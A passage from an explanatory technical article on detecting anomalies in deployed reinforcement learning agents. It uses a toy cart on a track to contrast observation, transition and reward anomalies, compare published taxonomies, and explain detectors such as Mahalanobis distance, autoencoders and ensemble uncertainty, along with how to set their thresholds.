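# Anomalies in what an agent sees and anomalies in how the world responds

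## Agents, environments and anomaly detectors

Anomaly detection in reinforcement learning is the task of noticing, while a trained agent is running, that it has met conditions unlike those it was trained in. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Training covers a limited set of conditions, often inside a simulator, and conditions in the real world usually differ. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a car whose brakes have weakened and of road signs that did not exist when the car learned to drive. They expect such mismatches to be normal. An agent can also make the problem worse by its own actions. In another of their examples, a shelf has changed position,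 the agent drives over it, and the fallen products block its way and damage it.

An agent can encounter something new in what it observes (an observation anomaly), in how the world responds to its actions (a transition anomaly) or in the reward it receives (a reward anomaly). These anomalies need different detectors, and it is not yet known which detectors give useful warning of unsafe behaviour.

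### One step of interaction

One example is a cart on a straight track. It learned its task at positions between 0 and 10 m, with a mean of 5 m and a standard deviation of 3 m. Each command to advance moves it 1.00 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. It must stop at a dock at 10 m, and there is a wall at 12 m.

At every step the environment is in some state s. For the cart, the state is its true position and anything else that affects what happens next, such as the grip of the floor. A sensor turns the state into an observation o, here a position reading. The agent chooses an action a, here advance or stop. The environment then moves to the next state s′ and produces a reward r, and the loop repeats from s′.

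The usual way to write this down is a Markov decision process, which Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, define as a tuple (S, A, P, R):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the cart, an advance from s leads to a position near s + 1.00 m, with a spread of 0.05 m.
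- R(s, a) is the reward. A counter on the cart's track pays it when the cart stops at the dock.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent reads a sensor and can't access the state directly, so the process also needs an observation function O(o | s), the probability of reading o when the state is s. In training, the cart's sensor returned its true position.

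The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a | o), usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each action. Some policies also take in earlier observations. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count slightly less than earlier ones.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, multiply these pieces into one joint probability for a whole step. In the notation above, for an agent that acts on its observation alone, it reads

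p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · O(o | s) · π(a | o) · P(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

Each factor represents a separate mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same. But the agent sees only some of the numbers the factors produce. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left of a scene with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored, so it still shows "left" 70% of the time. Two mechanisms have changed, but the agent can't detect this from its first readings. It can detect it only when it moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

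Checking whether a movement had its expected result requires a second learned model, called a world model. It predicts the next observation or state, and often the reward, from the past and the chosen action. Given a reading of 4 m and the command to advance, a world model of the cart predicts a reading of about 5 m. Many agents have a policy but no world model, in which case engineers can train one separately and use it only to monitor the agent.

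### Why a frozen policy goes on acting

After training, engineers commonly freeze the policy, which means that they fix the network's weights and let it run. The frozen policy is a function that maps any list of numbers of the right length to action probabilities that add up to one. The cart has two actions, "advance" and "stop". A reading of 37 m passes through the same multiplications as a reading of 3 m, and the result is still one of those two actions. The calculation includes no check of whether the input resembles the training data, and the cart has no action for reporting that something looks wrong.

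Neural networks often respond to unfamiliar inputs in a predictable way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then gave them inputs further and further from the training data. The outputs tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best single answer a network could give without using its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed offsets dominated the result. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to mislead a network.

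Whether that constant is a safe answer depends on the task. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a classifier a reward of 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a network cannot see its input, naming a class that makes up a share p of the data earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average. This is negative when p is below 0.8, so the best blind answer is normally to abstain. The network therefore becomes cautious on strange inputs because its designers let it abstain and set a high enough penalty for errors. The cart's constant would be less safe. On a run from 0 to 10 m, the cart advances ten times for every stop, so a policy that learned by copying such runs would, on the same pattern, drift towards "advance". This is an extrapolation, since Kang and colleagues studied prediction and classification, not policies that control a machine.

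Robots have shown the same failure to halt, making wrong movements that look as purposeful as correct ones. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In one task, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty space where it had stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before. Models that succeeded in over 90% of the standard tests had a success rate of zero under some of the changes. In a similar test in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the instruction named a different object in the same scene, and in nearly all runs the robot still went for the original one.

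### Fitting a detector and setting its threshold

An anomaly detector is a separate program that watches the stream of observations, actions and sometimes rewards. It gives each time step an anomaly score, which is higher when the step looks less like normal operation. Engineers generally fit the detector on normal runs alone. According to Müller and colleagues, this is because normal data are cheap, whereas anomalous data are scarce, expensive and often impossible to get, and no collection of them would be complete.

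In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) follow this procedure with a simulated lunar lander. They ran a frozen policy 30 times in the undisturbed simulator and fitted eight detectors to the recordings. They then scored new runs in which a fault began at step 166. For the cart, fitting a detector could be as simple as storing the mean and standard deviation of the readings. The detector would then score each new reading by its distance from the mean in standard deviations, so a reading of 8 m would score 1. Fitting can also mean training a large neural network to predict camera images.

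A score becomes an alarm when it passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold from normal runs too, preferably ones not used to fit the model, because a fitted model tends to score its own training data too low. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a world model to monitor a surgical robot at tasks such as picking up a needle. For each task, the researchers recorded 19 further successful runs and used the highest score from any of them as the threshold. If a new successful run is the same sort of run as the 19, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so the chance that it ranks first and sets off an alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This limit on false alarms depends only on successful runs, so it holds whatever failures look like but doesn't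 guarantee how many of them the detector will catch. It no longer holds if normal operation changes.

With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector raised an alarm in 2 of 80 successful test runs, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs. With a fixed camera, the same method caught 46.2%. Huang and colleagues also tried a popular shortcut, using the policy's own uncertainty as the warning sign. They trained three copies of the policy and measured how much the copies disagreed about the next movement. At the same 2.5% false-alarm rate, this measure caught only 32.2% of the failures.

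Normal scores may rise during a delicate phase of a task and fall again afterwards, so a detector can use a threshold that varies during the run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes one that still holds the rate of false alarms to a chosen level. When Huang and colleagues adapted it to their wrist-camera detector, the false alarms in their test runs disappeared, but the detection rate fell to 87.5%.

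It matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per run or per time step. A rate of 1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in more than 99% of normal 500-step runs if the steps were independent, though the real figure is lower because neighbouring scores usually resemble each other. Nasvytis and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, therefore set their threshold from the peak score of each run. How often real faults occur also matters. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, the surgical detector's rates would produce about 25 false alarms and fewer than 10 true ones. Operators who see mostly false alarms start to ignore alarms, which Müller and colleagues call alert fatigue.

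### Ranking and timing

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that scores steps at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose a detector assigns scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 to four normal steps of the cart, and 1.1, 2.0 and 3.5 to three anomalous steps. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of one normal and one anomalous step. The anomalous score of 1.1 is higher than three of the normal scores, and 2.0 and 3.5 are higher than all four. The anomalous step therefore scores higher in 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

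With a threshold of 1.5, the detector catches two of the three anomalous steps and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 4.0 it catches none, but the AUROC is still 0.92 because the ranking has not changed. A good AUROC means that some threshold would separate most of the steps, but an operator's detector may use a different one.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm. Mittag and colleagues introduced several faults, including a change in the simulator's physics that enlarged every movement of the lander. The best detector by AUROC under this fault scored 0.93, measured against the same time steps of undisturbed runs, but its first alarm came on average 297 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it had given in a set of normal data, and anomalous steps seldom scored that high.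 A detector with a slightly lower AUROC, 0.90, needed 27 steps.

Detection delays are hard to compare across experiments. Mittag and colleagues count a run with no alarm as a delay of the full 334 steps, so their averages combine late alarms with missing ones. Huang and colleagues report a mean delay of 0.98 seconds, but they average only over the failures their detector caught.

How much delay is tolerable depends on what the fallback policy does when it takes over after an alarm. The cart can stop if it still has room. Nasvytis and colleagues mention a car that parks itself at the roadside, and another option is to hand control to a person. Müller and colleagues warn against assuming that every anomaly is dangerous, and the cart example makes it easy to distinguish novelty from danger.

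### Four faults

Each of the following faults strikes the cart after training. The policy stays frozen, and whatever the description leaves out stays as it was.

- **Fault A:** the cart starts at 14 m on another track, which has the same floor and no wall.
- **Fault B:** the floor is slippery, and each command moves the cart 0.6 m.
- **Fault C:** the position sensor suddenly reads 2 m too high.
- **Fault D:** a faulty counter pays the reward at 5 m.

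## Anomalies in observations, transitions and rewards

The three kinds of anomaly correspond to different parts of the decision process:

- An observation anomaly is a reading unlike those met in training. The agent may have entered a state that training did not cover, which the sensor reports correctly (fault A). Or the observation function O(o | s) may have changed, so that the sensor returns a reading this state would not have produced before (fault C).
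- A transition anomaly is a change in P(s′ | s, a), so that the same action in the same state has a different result (fault B).
- A reward anomaly is a reward that differs from what the training data predict for that state and action, or that no longer tracks the intended task (fault D).

An observation can be anomalous even when its value is ordinary. Under fault C, the agent observes a position of 5 m, the average reading from training, when the cart is actually at 3 m. Only the pairing of that reading with a true position of 3 m is new, and the agent can't see the true position.

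An agent's reward can fall without a reward anomaly. Under fault B, the cart needs about 17 commands to reach the dock instead of 10, so it receives less reward per step, but the counter still gives the usual reward for stopping there. Wibowo and colleagues therefore define a reward shift by comparing rewards for the same state, action and next state.

A frozen policy doesn't take the reward as an input, so fault D doesn't change how the cart moves. A policy that is still learning would respond. Wibowo and colleagues let three standard algorithms learn to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid. They then raised the penalty for each step from 0.0001 to 0.1, and cut both the reward for reaching the target and the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1. The step penalties on any route of more than ten steps now exceeded the reward for reaching the target, and all three algorithms reached it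 less often than they did without the change. A reward that nobody has altered can also fail to track the task, because its designers wrote it badly.

### Competing schemes

Papers classify these cases differently. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes but not the dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition function. They adapted the terms from research on classifiers, where a semantic anomaly is an input from a new class. The analogy is loose because reinforcement learning has no class labels, and a "semantic" anomaly in this literature is usually a change in physics, such as different gravity.

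Two of their test set-ups show the distinction because they differ only in where random noise enters. In one, the simulator computes the next state correctly and then adds noise to what the agent reads. In the other, it adds noise to the state before computing what happens next. A 0.5 m error in one reading doesn't move the cart, but the same disturbance to its position moves it half a metre, and it stays there. Both kinds of anomaly can happen together. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a hailstorm, which obscures a car's cameras and makes the road slippery.

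Neither term fits fault A, in which the sensor works and the floor is the same. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, cover it with a category they call state-based, for an agent that reaches a state it seldom met in training. Their other category, environment-based, covers a changed transition function but also disturbed inputs and outputs, so a slippery floor and a faulty sensor get the same label. This makes some sense for a detector that treats readings as if they were the state, since a sudden error of 2 m in the reading looks like a jump of 2 m. Oddly, the state-based category also includes states where outcomes were already highly random in training, even if nothing has changed since. They assume that each state gives the same reward in training and deployment, which rules out fault D.

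Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, start from a different question: who could notice the change? World novelty is a state of the world unlike any in the agent's past. Formally, a state w* is novel if

min D(w, w*) > δ,

where the minimum runs over all past states w, D measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ is a threshold. In general, only an observer with full access to the world could check this. Observation novelty applies the same test to what comes through the sensors. Agent novelty depends on the agent's own response: it fails to match the input to anything it knows, or it marks the input as new.

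The combinations are the most useful part of the scheme. An imperceptible novelty is a change in the world that doesn't affect what the agent observes, such as a change to a second cart that the agent can't see and that never affects the first cart. A faux novelty is a strange observation of an unchanged world, such as when a transmission glitch corrupts the picture of a familiar scene. Fault C is also a faux novelty.

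Transition anomalies fit this scheme awkwardly. Boult and colleagues' main example is a simulated cart that must balance a pole. Their world state includes gravity, pole length and push force, but the agent observes only the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speeds of both. A change in gravity therefore counts as a new state, not a new transition function. To measure observation novelty, they put two worlds in the same observed state, apply the same action and compare the next observations. This tests for a transition anomaly, although the name "observation novelty" suggests a sensor problem.

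Boult and colleagues also distinguish novelty from harm. They simulated a near-optimal agent that planned its pushes using the wrong value for gravity or pole length. Over a wide range of values, it balanced the pole as well as before. But a steady sideways force that it had not accounted for reduced its performance, because such a force changes which way the agent should push.

Only some schemes include the reward. *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 conference poster by Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, lists hazards that a warehouse vehicle might not meet in training, such as workers, other robots, several goals and noisy sensors. It traces each hazard to a shift in one or two of five components: the states, the actions, the transitions, the reward and the starting distribution. Any of the five can shift, but they don't include an observation function, so a noisy sensor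 has to go under one of them. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, by Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), puts starting conditions and the measure of performance in one group and the dynamics in another. It defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what an agent has experienced, so that researchers can compare several agents on the same change.

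*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for changing the rules of small grid worlds partway through an experiment. The tool keeps the agent's mission fixed and leaves out changes of reward. Balloch and colleagues regard new goals as a subject for research on agents that learn many tasks. In one of the tool's changes, a yellow key stops opening a door and a blue key starts to. Balloch and colleagues classify this as a change to objects, but it is also a transition anomaly, since using the yellow key at the door now has a different result. A transition anomaly can also make a task easier, as when another change makes lava harmless and opens new routes to the goal.

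For the cart's four faults, four of the schemes give these labels:

| Fault | Nasvytis and colleagues | Prashant and colleagues | Boult and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new track | no category | state-based | world and observation novelty | initial state |
| B: slippery floor | semantic | environment-based | world and observation novelty | transition dynamics |
| C: sensor reads too high | sensory | environment-based | faux novelty | observation mechanism |
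| D: counter pays at 5 m | no category | ruled out by assumption | no separate category | reward mechanism |

### A changed sensor or a new place

Faults A and C are both observation anomalies because the agent encounters both through its readings. A single reading of 14 m could equally come from a working sensor on a new track or from a cart at 9 m whose sensor reads 5 m too high. But engineers could extend the training to cover the new track, whereas they would have to repair or recalibrate the faulty sensor.

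For agents that use a camera, Wibowo and colleagues assign scenery that stays fixed during a run to the initial state, the camera's position and angle to the observation mechanism, and lights that move during the run to the transition dynamics. They used this rule to sort published results for a simulated robot hand, in which researchers had trained policies from images and then altered the scene or the camera. With a training method called PIE-G, success fell by about 30% under the largest changes of colour and texture and by about 81% under the largest changes of camera view. With another method, SGQN, success fell more when the scene changed (about 64%) than when the camera did (43%). A policy that performs well in new scenery may therefore fail when the camera view changes.

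Papers also disagree about unfamiliar states that an agent reaches by itself. If the cart rolls on to 11 m during a run, it is in a state that training did not cover, and Prashant and colleagues would count that as an anomaly. Wibowo and colleagues would not, because their scheme counts only a change in where runs start as a shift in the state. They would treat the unfamiliar position as a consequence of some other change, perhaps in the floor or the sensor. The broader definition is more practical for a detector, which has only the unfamiliar reading to work with.

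### Hard cases

Suppose the cart's motor sticks, so the cart stays still when commanded to advance. If the action a is the command that the policy issues, this is a transition anomaly, because the same command in the same state now has a different result. If a is instead the wheel movement recorded in the log, the transition looks normal, because the wheels stayed still and so did the cart. Wibowo and colleagues use the command, and they count noise added after the policy chooses its action as a change in the transitions. They have a separate category, policy implementation, for changes in how the hardware computes the policy, such as rounding the network's outputs more coarsely. None of the three kinds of anomaly covers such a change, since the agent may choose a different action from the same reading while the sensor, the floor and the counter all work as before.

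A delay can make an observation anomaly and a transition anomaly look the same to the agent. Suppose the cart's readings start to arrive one step late. As the cart passes through 3, 4, 5 and 6 m, the agent reads 3, 3, 4 and 5 m. If instead the motor starts to carry out each command one step late, the cart is at 3, 3, 4 and 5 m, and the sensor reports this correctly. The late reading is by definition an observation anomaly and the late motor a transition anomaly, but the agent reads the same numbers in both cases. The cart also stops at 11 m in both cases, because when the reading reaches 10 m, either the cart is already at 11 m or the motor still has one advance to carry out. With a delay of two steps, the cart would reach the wall.

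This equivalence is general. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) credits it to a 2003 paper by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht. An agent may also need time to compute its action. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the total of the three delays matters for the agent's decisions.

The behaviour of other agents is part of the environment. If a second cart on the same track starts braking where it used to keep moving, the first cart faces a transition anomaly. An engineer who models both carts together would say that the second cart's policy has changed, not the physics. Wibowo and colleagues accept that the label depends on this choice of viewpoint. They also point out that movement alone is not a shift. If obstacles always moved one cell per step in training, the transitions change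 only when the obstacles start to move two cells or at random.

The hardest case is a change in a hidden variable. It counts as a transition anomaly here if it alters what follows from an observed position and an action. Fault B qualifies because the agent reads only its position, and the same command from the same position now moves the cart 0.6 m instead of 1.00 m. This definition is more useful than a strict reading, on which fault B doesn't change P at all, because the cart's full state includes the grip of the floor and short movements are expected when grip is low. Boult and colleagues apply the strict reading to gravity.

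Whether a change is an anomaly also depends on what varied during training. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota et al., 2021) divides the hidden properties of an environment into those that varied in training and those that stayed constant. A robot that learned to lift blocks of many weights should cope with another weight, but a weak motor is new to it if its motors were always healthy in training. Similarly, if the cart had trained on many kinds of floor, a movement of 0.6 m might have been normal.

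### Two faults with the same readings

A detector for the cart receives only readings and commands, so it gives the same scores to two faults that produce the same readings and commands, however good its model is.

Suppose the cart starts at 0 m and its reading rises by 0.6 m with each command. The floor may be slippery, so that the cart moves only 0.6 m and the reading is correct. Or the sensor may under-read, showing 60% of the cart's true position while the cart moves the usual 1 m.

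Let x be the true position and e the random variation in a normal advance. With the faulty sensor, one advance gives

x′ = x + 1.00 + e, and the reading is o = 0.6x.

Multiplying the first equation by 0.6 gives the change in the reading:

o′ = o + 0.6 + 0.6e.

On the slippery floor, the reading equals the position. If the random variation shrinks in proportion to the movement, one advance again gives o′ = o + 0.6 + 0.6e. The readings then follow the same equation under both faults, and because the policy receives only the readings, it issues the same commands.

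On the slippery floor, the cart stops at the dock, only later than usual. With the faulty sensor, it passes the dock when the reading is 6 m and hits the wall on the twelfth command, when the reading is 7.2 m. It would have to travel 10/0.6, or about 16.7 m, for the reading to reach 10 m. The two sets of readings are the same until the cart hits the wall and the faulty sensor's reading stops rising. The reward can't be used to tell the two cases apart any earlier, because the counter gives a reward only when the cart stops at the dock.

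Whether a sensor fault and a slippery floor look the same depends on how the sensor measures distance. If the fault began when the cart was at 5 m, a sensor that shrank the whole distance would suddenly show 3 m, which a slippery floor could not cause. A sensor that adds up small movements would not jump, so the two faults would still look the same.

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, proved that this kind of ambiguity can remain however much data the agent collects and whatever sequence of actions it takes. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one whose state the agent can't see directly.) Their example has three positions, and the agent can recognise only the left end. The other two produce identical observations under every action. One action, "float", moves the system at random.

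They compare two versions of this system. In the first, floating leads from the left end to one of the look-alike positions with probability 0.5, and back from it with probability 0.5. In the second, their construction gives about 0.526 and 0.475. In both, floating leaves the system at the left end with probability 0.4, and the other look-alike position has no direct way back. The chance of being at the left end after two floats is then

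The first version gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41, and the second gives 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.526 × 0.475 ≈ 0.41.

The higher chance of leaving and the lower chance of returning cancel out. Shaw and colleagues show that the same holds for every other sequence of actions and observations. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) proves a related result for systems in which two hidden states look the same at any single step. Under its conditions, the error in a fitted model may not shrink to zero even with infinitely many runs.

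Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that a model has the right internal mechanism. When Shaw and colleagues fitted models with expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm, it repeatedly converged on models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong internal probabilities.

A detector can still raise an alarm, because a rise of 0.6 m is unusual whichever fault caused it. After one command the cart is at 0.6 m or 1.00 m, and it can safely stop at either position. The cause matters if the operator wants the cart to continue. Driving until the reading is 10 m works if the floor is slippery but causes a crash if the sensor is faulty.

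### What breaks the tie

The most direct remedy is a second sensor. After ten commands, the cart's position sensor reads 6 m under either fault. A rangefinder would measure 6 m to the wall if the floor is slippery and 2 m if the position sensor under-reads. A wheel counter would not help, because the wheels turn by the same amount whether or not they slip. The two sensors should also be unlikely to fail together. Two cameras, for example, might both fail in a hailstorm.

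How often each fault occurs also provides information. Suppose floors become slippery nine times as often as sensors under-read. Both faults explain the readings equally well, so by Bayes' rule the readings don't change the odds. The probability of a slippery floor is 90% after the first unusual reading and still 90% after the eleventh. That may be enough for a mechanic to decide what to check first, but a 10% chance of hitting the wall is probably too high to let the cart continue.

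Knowing the possible faults helps more when each fault leaves its own pattern. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) describes a classifier that chose from a known list of conditions for digital twins, which are simulations that track a physical system as it runs. It identified changed dynamics about 80% of the time and a drifting sensor about 99.6% of the time, because changed dynamics altered the gain (the ratio of output to input) and drift added an offset. It recognised a noisy sensor only about 21% of the time and otherwise mostly reported normal operation, because noise spread the errors out without moving their average much. The cart's under-reading sensor alters the gain, so a classifier of this type would probably mistake it for changed dynamics.

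The agent can also run a test. Sontakke and colleagues describe an autopilot that has learned to land in crosswinds, on an aircraft that then loses an engine. The autopilot might mistake the strange readings for a strong crosswind and send more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might swing the nose from side to side, notice that the aircraft responds poorly, and conclude that an engine has failed.

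GalilAI automates this kind of experiment. When a robot fails to lift a block, the method first collects the training environments most similar to the current one, here those with heavy blocks. It then searches for a sequence of actions that splits these environments and the current one into two clearly separate groups, based on what the robot observes. If the block is only heavy, the current environment responds like the similar training environments, and no clean split appears. If a motor is broken, some sequence of actions leaves the current environment in a group of its own, and GalilAI classifies it as outside the training conditions.

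Sontakke and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-fingered robot and on simulated walking robots, with ten runs at each setting. On the three-fingered robot, it detected every change in how often the sensors delivered readings, and it raised no false alarms. It was less reliable for small changes. For example, it often missed a body mass of 0.8 or 1.2 times normal in two of the three walking robots. Some of the experiments it found make physical sense. A robot let itself fall to measure gravity independently of its own mass, and it stood on its head to test its mass without interference from friction.

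In its current form, GalilAI would not tell the cart's two possible faults apart. It reports only whether the environment is familiar, and the floor's grip and the sensor's scale both stayed constant in training, so it should report either fault as unfamiliar. The cart also has too few actions to distinguish the faults, because both predict the same readings after "advance" and after "stop". A third command, a gentle advance, could separate them. If the wheels grip when they turn slowly, the reading would rise by the full 1.00 m on the slippery floor but by only 0.6 m with the faulty sensor. An engineer who suspects these two faults can work out that test beforehand. GalilAI has to find its tests by trial and error, which is harmless in a simulator but risky on a real machine that may already be faulty.

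## Detectors that score observations and detectors that score transitions

Most detectors run no tests of this kind. They compute a score from the readings and commands of an ordinary run. Some compare each reading with the training readings, and others compare each change in the readings with the change that a model predicts. For the cart, the simplest detector of each sort takes one line:

- observation score of a reading o: |o − 5| / 3
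- transition score of an advance from reading o to reading o′: |o′ − o − 1.00| / 0.05

Both scores count standard deviations. In training, the highest observation score was about 1.67, at either end of the track. If every movement has its average length, faults A to C give these scores:

| Fault | What happens | Observation score | Transition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new track | the sensor reads 14 m, then an advance takes it to 15 m | 3 | 0 |
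| B: slippery floor | an advance takes the reading from 5.4 to 6 m | 0.33 | 8 |
| C: sensor reads too high, at onset | the cart moves from 5 to 6 m, and the reading goes from 5 to 8 m | 1 | 40 |
| C, one step later | the cart moves from 6 to 7 m, and the reading goes from 8 to 9 m | 1.33 | 0 |

The observation score exposes only fault A. The transition score exposes fault B at every command, but it exposes fault C for only one step, because subtracting one reading from the next cancels a constant error. After that step, both scores stay ordinary until the cart stops at 8 m, where its sensor reads 10 m. Practical detectors use richer models than a mean and a fixed step of 1.00 m, but most have the same gaps.

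### Distances and densities

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the training observations o₁, o₂, … and scores a new one by its distance to the closest of them:

z = min over i of ‖o − oᵢ‖.

At 14 m, the cart is 4 m from the closest training reading. Haider, Roscher and colleagues built a detector of this type in *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024) for a simulated robot arm that carries a box to a target. Each observation held 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the target, and the store held 100 normal runs. Plain distance weights all the numbers equally, so ordinary changes in some can hide an unusual value in one that rarely varies.

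The Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure from 1936, corrects for this. Mittag and colleagues use it in the form

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the training data and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. For a single number the formula reduces to ((x − μ)/σ)², the square of the cart's observation score.

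A mean and a covariance describe one elliptical cloud of data, and training data may have another shape. If the cart had trained only near 1 m and near 9 m, the mean would still be 5 m, and a reading of 5 m would score zero although the cart had never been there. A kernel density estimate handles this case by placing a small bump K of width h on each of the n training points and adding them up:

p(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h), with score z = −log p(x).

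Here d is the number of dimensions. If the bumps are too narrow, every new reading looks strange, and if they are too wide, the gap at 5 m fills in. The method also needs far more data as d grows. The lunar lander's observation has six continuous numbers and two yes-or-no flags. Dividing each continuous number into ten intervals gives 10⁶ × 4 = 4 million cells, but 30 training runs of at most 500 steps give no more than 15,000 points.

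One way to reduce the dimensions is to score what the policy network computes from an observation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the list of numbers f(o) in the layer just before the network's output and compress it further with a standard statistical method. They group the training data by the action the policy chose, fit a mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c to each action c, and score the distance to the closest group:

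M(o) = min over c of (f(o) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(o) − μ_c).

If each group has a Gaussian distribution, the distance from an observation to its own group follows a chi-squared distribution, so chi-squared tables give the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate. Taking the minimum over groups can only lower the score, so it adds no false alarms. The threshold's accuracy depends on how well the Gaussian assumption holds. Zhang and colleagues also handle recordings that already contain faulty observations, which inflate the covariance and so hide similar faults later. Their robust version fits the mean and covariance to the tightest cluster of a chosen number of points.

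A detector that uses the policy's features can miss anomalies because training shapes those features for choosing actions. If the network ignores part of the observation, a change in that part won't affect the score.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder f compresses an input to a few numbers, and the decoder g rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train the pair on normal data and use the rebuilding error as the anomaly score:

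z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

Suppose the cart also has a rangefinder that measures its distance to a wall at the 12 m mark. In training, the rangefinder and position readings always add up to 12 m, so an autoencoder can store one number and rebuild both readings from it. Under fault C, with the cart at 6 m, the position sensor reads 8 m and the rangefinder 6 m, which add up to 14 m. The closest pair that adds up to 12 m is 7 m and 5 m, so an ideal autoencoder gives an error of 1² + 1² = 2. This error lasts as long as the fault, while the transition score returns to zero after one step.

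If the position reading is its only input, the autoencoder has nothing to compress. It could learn to copy its input, and it would then copy 14 m as accurately as 4 m. Mittag and colleagues list as the method's main limitation that a flexible autoencoder can rebuild some anomalous inputs too well.

A recent variant, *Beyond Penalization* (2026), makes copying harder by adding random noise to a state or an action. A diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) then cleans it up, and the score is the distance between the result and the original. The stronger the noise, the more of the original the model has to fill in from what it learned in training. The paper uses the score while a policy is learning from a fixed set of recordings, to flag states and actions that the recordings do not support. The same score could also monitor a finished policy.

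### The policy's own uncertainty

A policy that outputs probabilities provides a score for free, the entropy of its choice:

H = −Σ π(a | o) log π(a | o), summed over the actions.

For the cart, H is 0.69 when "advance" and "stop" are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. H can miss unfamiliar inputs because a network can give one action a high probability even on an input unlike its training data. If the cart's policy gives "advance" a probability of 99% at 14 m, fault A has a lower score than a decision near the dock where both actions are about equally likely.

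Later methods therefore try to isolate epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training data would remove. According to Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, the first practical detector for reinforcement learning was a 2019 method by Sedlmeier and colleagues that scored the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's actions. A common way to estimate it is to train M models on different random samples of the training data and measure how far their outputs ŝ₁, …, ŝ_M lie from their average s̄:

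z = (1/M) · Σ ‖ŝ_m − s̄‖².

Models usually agree where they had plenty of data and disagree where they had little. Detectors that apply the formula to models that predict the next state still don't score transitions, because the formula has no term for the state that actually followed. On the slippery floor at 4 m, all the cart's models would predict 5 m, so the score would be close to zero even though the cart had reached only 4.6 m.

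Uncertainty can still provide information that a transition score lacks. Prashant and colleagues consider uncertainty about value, the expected sum of future rewards. They reason that if the value is uncertain while the present transition is normal, the cause must lie in a later step, because a state's value depends on the states that follow it. They count the present step as normal but note that the agent may run into problems later. If uncertainty about value is low but the transition is improbable, the environment may have changed in a way that an estimator trained before the change can't reflect.

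### Windows of readings

A third approach, between scoring single readings and modelling transitions, is to score a stretch of recent readings. Nasvytis and colleagues developed it because one-step prediction errors can miss faults that persist over time, such as a smudge on a camera lens.

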